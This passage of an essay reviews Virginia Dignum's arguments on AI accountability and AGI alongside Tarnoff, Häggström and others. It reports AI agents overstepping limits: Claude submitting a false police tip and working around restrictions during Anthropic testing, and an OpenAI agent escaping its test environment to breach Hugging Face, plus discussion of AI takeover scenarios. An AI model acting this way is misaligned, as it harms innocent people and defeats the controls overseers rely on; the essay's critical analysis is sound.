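Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip does not obviously fit that description, since Claude seems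 to have been doing roughly what its instructions asked for. Claude was not resisting shutdown either, but the case is still useful for testing Dignum's claim that human decisions lie behind whatever influence AI has.

Anthropic was responsible, and nobody seriously suggested blaming Claude. The police said in a statement that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic stopped the automated test, added a validation step and informed the authorities. So far, apart from the delay, this is how Dignum thinks accountability should work.

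It is harder to say who chose the act. Someone at Anthropic decided to run the model on live websites, pick the pages at random and let the model submit forms without a person's approval. But no person chose the police site, decided to send a tip or wrote the words. The model selected this action from the enormous number possible in the test. People decided much less here than an official does when accepting a computer's recommendation about a house.

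During the 72 days, Anthropic was responsible for the tip but could not correct it, because nobody there knew about it. The spam label limited the damage. A more convincing tip, with a name and a phone number, might have sent detectives to question an innocent person before anyone at the company noticed.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. The police tip looks like one of the easier cases. He also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July that its systems had evaded technical controls during cybersecurity tests. The Straits Times reports that in one such case an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was responsible for that too,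 but the agent got past a limit the company's staff had set, which is a problem for Dignum's assurance that "we set the limits."

### Poor control as a choice

Dignum could answer Tarnoff, and perhaps Chesterman, by saying that poor control is itself a choice, since developers decide to build systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, connect them to the internet and sell them. After the false tip, Anthropic turned off internet access for Claude in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, a step it could have taken before July. Companies could also adopt the more predictable designs that Dignum and Dignum recommend, though these are somewhat less flexible.

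This answer is strong on blame, because a company that releases a product it knows is unpredictable should not be able to use that unpredictability as an excuse. It is weaker on danger, because it accepts that people can build systems they do not control. The choice also has to come early enough. Anthropic may have believed in July that its safeguards were adequate, and with a much more capable system, a company might discover that its safeguards were inadequate only when it was too late to switch anything off.

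Häggström describes a report from June 2026 in which Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, but rejected pausing on its own because less careful competitors would catch up. He concludes that governments have to intervene and stop the race towards superintelligence. *On Magnifica Humanitas* starts from very different premises but similarly argues that societies may legitimately decide not to develop certain AI systems, and that moratoriums in specific areas are compatible with progress. Bengio and Elmoznino recommend building AI that works more like a useful tool and less like a conscious agent, whereas Dignum considers AI a tool already.

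Häggström thinks disagreements like this come from two views of why AI is dangerous. Some critics worry that it is not intelligent enough, pointing to biased decisions and invented facts, while others, including him, worry that it is becoming too intelligent for people to control. He accuses the first group of playing down AI's abilities even when those abilities are the danger. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking.

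Dignum only partly fits this division. The 2023 article she coordinated, which described fairly weak AI as the biggest risk, fits the worry that AI is not intelligent enough. But her principle that people must answer for AI applies however capable it becomes. The July 2026 incidents do not favour one view over the other, because the false tip showed poor judgement by a small model, while breaking into Hugging Face took considerable skill.

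Häggström once hoped that the two groups of critics could unite, since both distrust the leading companies and want far-reaching regulation. He now doubts it, because they disagree deeply about where AI is heading. They might still agree on particular rules, such as requiring a person to approve a murder tip before an AI agent could send it. Someone worried about false accusations and someone worried about AI takeover would both have reason to insist on that rule.

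## The AI Paradox on AGI and human cooperation

In *The AI Paradox* (2026), published a month after her letter to the Guardian, Dignum turns from what AI systems are to what AI companies are trying to build. The book has eight chapters, each on one paradox. According to Princeton University Press's contents list, the seventh chapter, on the superintelligence paradox, is 22 pages long, whereas her 2019 textbook spent about three pages on superintelligence.

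### Intelligence as a group achievement

Dignum writes that human intelligence evolved on a foundation of cooperation, communication and group living, so intelligence has never emerged in isolation. The companies pursuing AGI want a single machine that can do everything by itself, and she thinks this misunderstands what intelligence is. Tarnoff quotes her view that "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation."

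She gave a shorter version of the argument to Carnegie Council in July 2026. She argued that two people working together are already more intelligent than either alone, so if AGI means a system more intelligent than any one person, a society that collaborates well already qualifies ("we altogether are AGI").

For example, if three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 78 per cent of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (0.441). The group does better than any of its members without any of them improving.

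Dignum had been making a similar case since at least December 2024, when she discussed AGI with Daniel Faggella, head of research at the firm Emerj. According to the episode notes for The AI in Business Podcast's *AI Futures* (2024), she proposed shifting the focus from AGI and existential risk to "Human General Intelligence", meaning collaboration among people and machines that augment them. The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, similarly said in a talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, according to Harvard University's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025).

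Dignum's argument depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If AGI only has to be more intelligent than one person, a good committee or a large company qualifies. But people who worry about AI takeover have in mind a machine that could outdo the governments and companies trying to stop it. Dignum gives a good reason to value cooperation without showing that machines could never exceed what cooperating people can do.

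### A bad aim or an impossible one

The book claims that AGI is the wrong thing to aim for. It also makes a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that machines will never attain the full range of human intelligence.

To support the claim about worth, Dignum argues that the most pressing problems do not come from a shortage of intelligence. In a blog post also called *The AI Paradox* (2026), she describes climate change, inequality and the erosion of democracy as problems of governance, coordination and collective will. This is plausible for climate change, where governments already know many of the steps they could take, but less so for an untreatable cancer, where researchers don't know what would work.

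She also objects to the cost. She told Carnegie Council that money invested in AI can't be invested in something else, and that much of it comes from the public and pension funds. By her account, a documentary clip shows OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he tells investors that the company will build a powerful AI and then ask it how to earn them a return. She would rather people used AI to support human collaboration.

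These objections to pursuing AGI make takeover less likely only if they persuade people to stop. A company can pursue a foolish aim and achieve it, and the fact that the money should have gone elsewhere will not make the resulting system safer. The claim that machines cannot acquire the abilities a takeover would need is different, because if it is true, takeover will not happen, whatever companies aim for.

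Dignum writes that AI will never fully replace "uniquely human traits", however advanced it becomes. She argues that expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence is like expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs soon because engineers keep improving how they fly.

The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that progress in one ability brings all the others. But making aeroplanes fly better has never brought them closer to laying eggs, whereas training LLMs to predict text has also made them better at programming and mathematics. The claim is also a prediction, and Dignum says in her blog post that she built the book around paradoxes because predictions about AI "age badly".

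### Proofs and office work

Dignum says AI is good at data analysis, logical reasoning and language, but struggles with creativity, empathy, moral discernment, complex reasoning and reasoning about how concepts relate. She calls LLMs an incredible advance, but denies that they comprehend anything, and writes that they "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data".

Tarnoff replies that researchers agree on this far less than she suggests. Some disagree about what an LLM is doing when it produces an answer, which is a question of fact, and others about what words such as "reasoning" and "comprehension" mean. She calls LLMs "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster" because they stitch together fragments of language without understanding. Tarnoff thinks the comparison doesn't fit, since the monster in Mary Shelley's novel teaches himself to read and loves *Paradise Lost*.

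Test results can show whether AI does the things Dignum says it struggles with, though they cannot settle what "comprehension" means. In 2026 OpenAI presented outside experts with an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof addresses half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

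*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) describes how a committee of five experts assessed the proof. A computer could confirm that the formal proof was valid, but the committee had to decide whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee formulated stronger tests, which the proof passed.

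This work is hard to describe without mentioning complex reasoning or relationships between concepts. Dignum could call it logical reasoning, which she grants to AI, but that would make the category so broad that little would be left for people to be better at. Results from a different kind of test are harder to explain by stored patterns alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test that puts models in unfamiliar environments and counts the actions they need. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of the levels.

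Results from ordinary work support her more. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye judged the results by the standard they apply to human work, and the two leading models averaged 65 per cent.

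Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. The Yang–Mills proof was partly easy to grade, since a computer could check its validity, but much of people's work is not.

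Even so, Dignum's claims about complex reasoning and conceptual relationships are out of date. Her claim about creativity is harder to test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) saw creativity and judgement in a video that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single request. He calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which make up a large part of most jobs.

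The Epoch results suggest that people are still better at much ordinary work, as Dignum would expect, but they only weakly support the word "never". When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. According to Hong and colleagues, he expected it to manage at least some of them by the end of the decade.

Neither the proof nor the office tasks bear on moral responsibility. Douglas and colleagues found that the Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. OpenAI has to answer for that, however good the model is at mathematics. Dignum's point about fairness still holds for a similar reason. She argues that a system can reduce measurable bias and still treat people unjustly, because deciding what is fair is a moral and political task. If a city follows an AI system's advice on how to share out scarce housing, the city has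 still chosen to do so.

The book's first paradox also holds up, though less impressively. The paradox is that the more AI can do, the more it highlights what is irreplaceable in human intelligence. Dignum told Carnegie Council that people stop counting chess programs and spam filters as AI once they work, and that AI is usually defined as whatever it "cannot do yet". Similarly, if people stop counting each ability as irreplaceably human once a machine acquires it, no result could contradict the paradox, and it would not predict which ability machines will acquire next.

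### Danger without human likeness

According to the Kirkus Reviews review of *The AI Paradox*, Dignum answers Bengio's warnings by saying that AI systems lack humanlike motives and drives, and that people should worry more about those who develop, own and deploy them. People who fear an AI takeover can accept both points. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine has no feelings about people but has a use for the atoms they are made of.

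This argument depends on superior ability at particular tasks, such as hacking, planning and persuasion. Bengio defines superhuman AI this way, as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* objects, much as Dignum might, that this treats people as no more than machines for optimising tasks. That is a reasonable complaint about how Bengio describes people, but it doesn't make the system he describes any less capable or dangerous.

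Dignum's doubts would count for more if they concerned the abilities an AI would need for a takeover, and some of them may. Gaining control that people could not take back would presumably require months of work in changing conditions, with many chances to make a mistake and be caught. A model that falls short of an employer's standard on office tasks would probably be bad at that. This is some reason to doubt that the models of late 2026 could take over, but it will hold only as long as models keep falling short on such tasks.

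An awkward consequence of the superintelligence paradox is that if cooperation makes people so capable, cooperating machines might become more capable in the same way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for many smaller minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing thinking system. According to Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 years on* (2024), his main claim is that superintelligence poses an existential risk. Häggström quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as hoping to build "a country of geniuses in a data center", which also describes a group.

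Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* that OpenAI has already coordinated as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize questions, about the equations for how fluids move. The work took 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take a person working 1,760 hours a year 500 years, though an hour of an agent's work is hardly equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

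Machines do not automatically benefit from cooperation, however. The three voters did better than one because they made different mistakes. Three copies of a model that always made the same mistakes would be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one copy. Variety is an advantage of human groups, and Dignum could emphasize it more. But developers can also seek variety by combining different models or giving agents different instructions. A single model that is right 80 per cent of the time would also do better than the three voters.

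She could also point out that people were part of this collective. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used. Dignum told Carnegie Council that people and machines together could become a more powerful kind of AGI than either alone, and the Navier–Stokes result fits that description quite well. But the two mathematicians had no say in how OpenAI used their idea, and Córdoba said they were "a little bit in shock".

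### Two ways to deny that AGI is inevitable

Dignum told Carnegie Council that AI, unlike the weather, is made by people, and so is the story that it is inevitable. In her view, a small group makes the decisions while everyone else feels powerless to choose anything different, including not building AI. She linked this to a wider habit of hurrying. She said people should ask why they want more efficiency and whether AI suits their problem before joining a race towards what is "probably some kind of cliff".

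Häggström rejects inevitability as well. He sees three main ways in which humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe:

1. A technical obstacle stops AI from becoming able to overpower people.
2. Giving AI goals that fit human values turns out to be much easier than expected.
3. People halt the race to superintelligence and allow it to resume only when they have guarantees of safety, if ever.

He has no patience with those who call the third impossible, because he thinks their fatalism helps to make itself true.

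Dignum wants people to take back decisions that a few companies now make for them. She would want that even if AGI could never exist, and her reason applies to a badly designed welfare system as well as to a superintelligence. Häggström wants a halt because he thinks AGI's successors could kill everyone, perhaps by the early 2030s. This reason applies only to the most capable systems, but it is far more urgent for them.

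Dignum's claim about possibility amounts to a bet on Häggström's first route, since it implies that AI will never gain the abilities a takeover needs. Häggström asks people who make such bets to say how confident they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dignum is 90 per cent sure machines will never have those abilities, and thinks there is an even chance that their goals will be harmless if they do. The remaining risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. Häggström compares his position to buying fire insurance, which people do when the risk is much smaller, without predicting that their house will burn down.

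Dignum may be closer to Häggström's third route than she used to be. The 2023 article she coordinated called for governance rather than a pause, but by 2026 she listed "not building it" first among people's options. That is not a call to halt AGI research, and she could mean only that people should decline particular systems. Häggström would not let companies go ahead as soon as they had solved the safety problem, because he thinks people should not have their lives uprooted without their consent. This is close to Dignum's demand that everyone have a voice in where AI goes.

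### Brakes, smaller models and closed doors

The book uses the car as its main model for regulation. Cars cause accidents, but regulation has helped make them much safer than they were 50 years ago. Dignum compares today's AI to a car without brakes or seatbelts. She adds that brakes let drivers go faster, and that without rules people may lose trust in AI and refuse to use it.

LLMs are opaque, as Tarnoff points out, and engineers who cannot find out why a system failed will struggle to fix the fault in the next model. The car comparison works better for rule-based systems, which Dignum recommended to Carnegie Council as more transparent and easier to govern than systems built from data.

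She also proposes replacing very large general models with a mix of smaller, specialised ones that workers could use in ways that respect their expertise. This would weaken the largest technology companies, whose power comes from being the only ones with enough computing infrastructure to train and run the large models. Although she does not propose it to reduce the risk of AI takeover, it would probably do so more than her other remedies, because a model that only reads X-rays, for example, cannot plan a cyberattack. The protection would weaken if a company linked hundreds of specialised models under a coordinating program, because together they might have the general abilities that each lacked.

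Her last remedy is wider participation. Technologists, ethicists, policymakers and communities would work out the rules together, and international organisations would lead on the most urgent questions. Clegg (2026), reviewing *The AI Paradox*, recommends the book for its ideas but finds it much stronger on problems than on solutions. He doubts that the international bodies she relies on can do much. Tarnoff sees her proposals as reflecting a very European faith that government, industry and civil society can harmonise their interests. He notes that the technology giants are fighting the European Union's regulators "tooth and nail".

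Tarnoff would instead contain AI, at least in the short term, by restricting it to certain spheres and functions. He does not say which ones, or who would enforce the limits. Dignum's rules are meant to help AI spread through society safely, but Tarnoff thinks it unwise to help the industry make LLMs indispensable at all. Dignum's approach would presumably let the Lisbon housing office use an LLM if the system passed inspection and a named official was accountable for each allocation. If the city followed Tarnoff, it might decide that an LLM should not allocate houses even if it did the job well.
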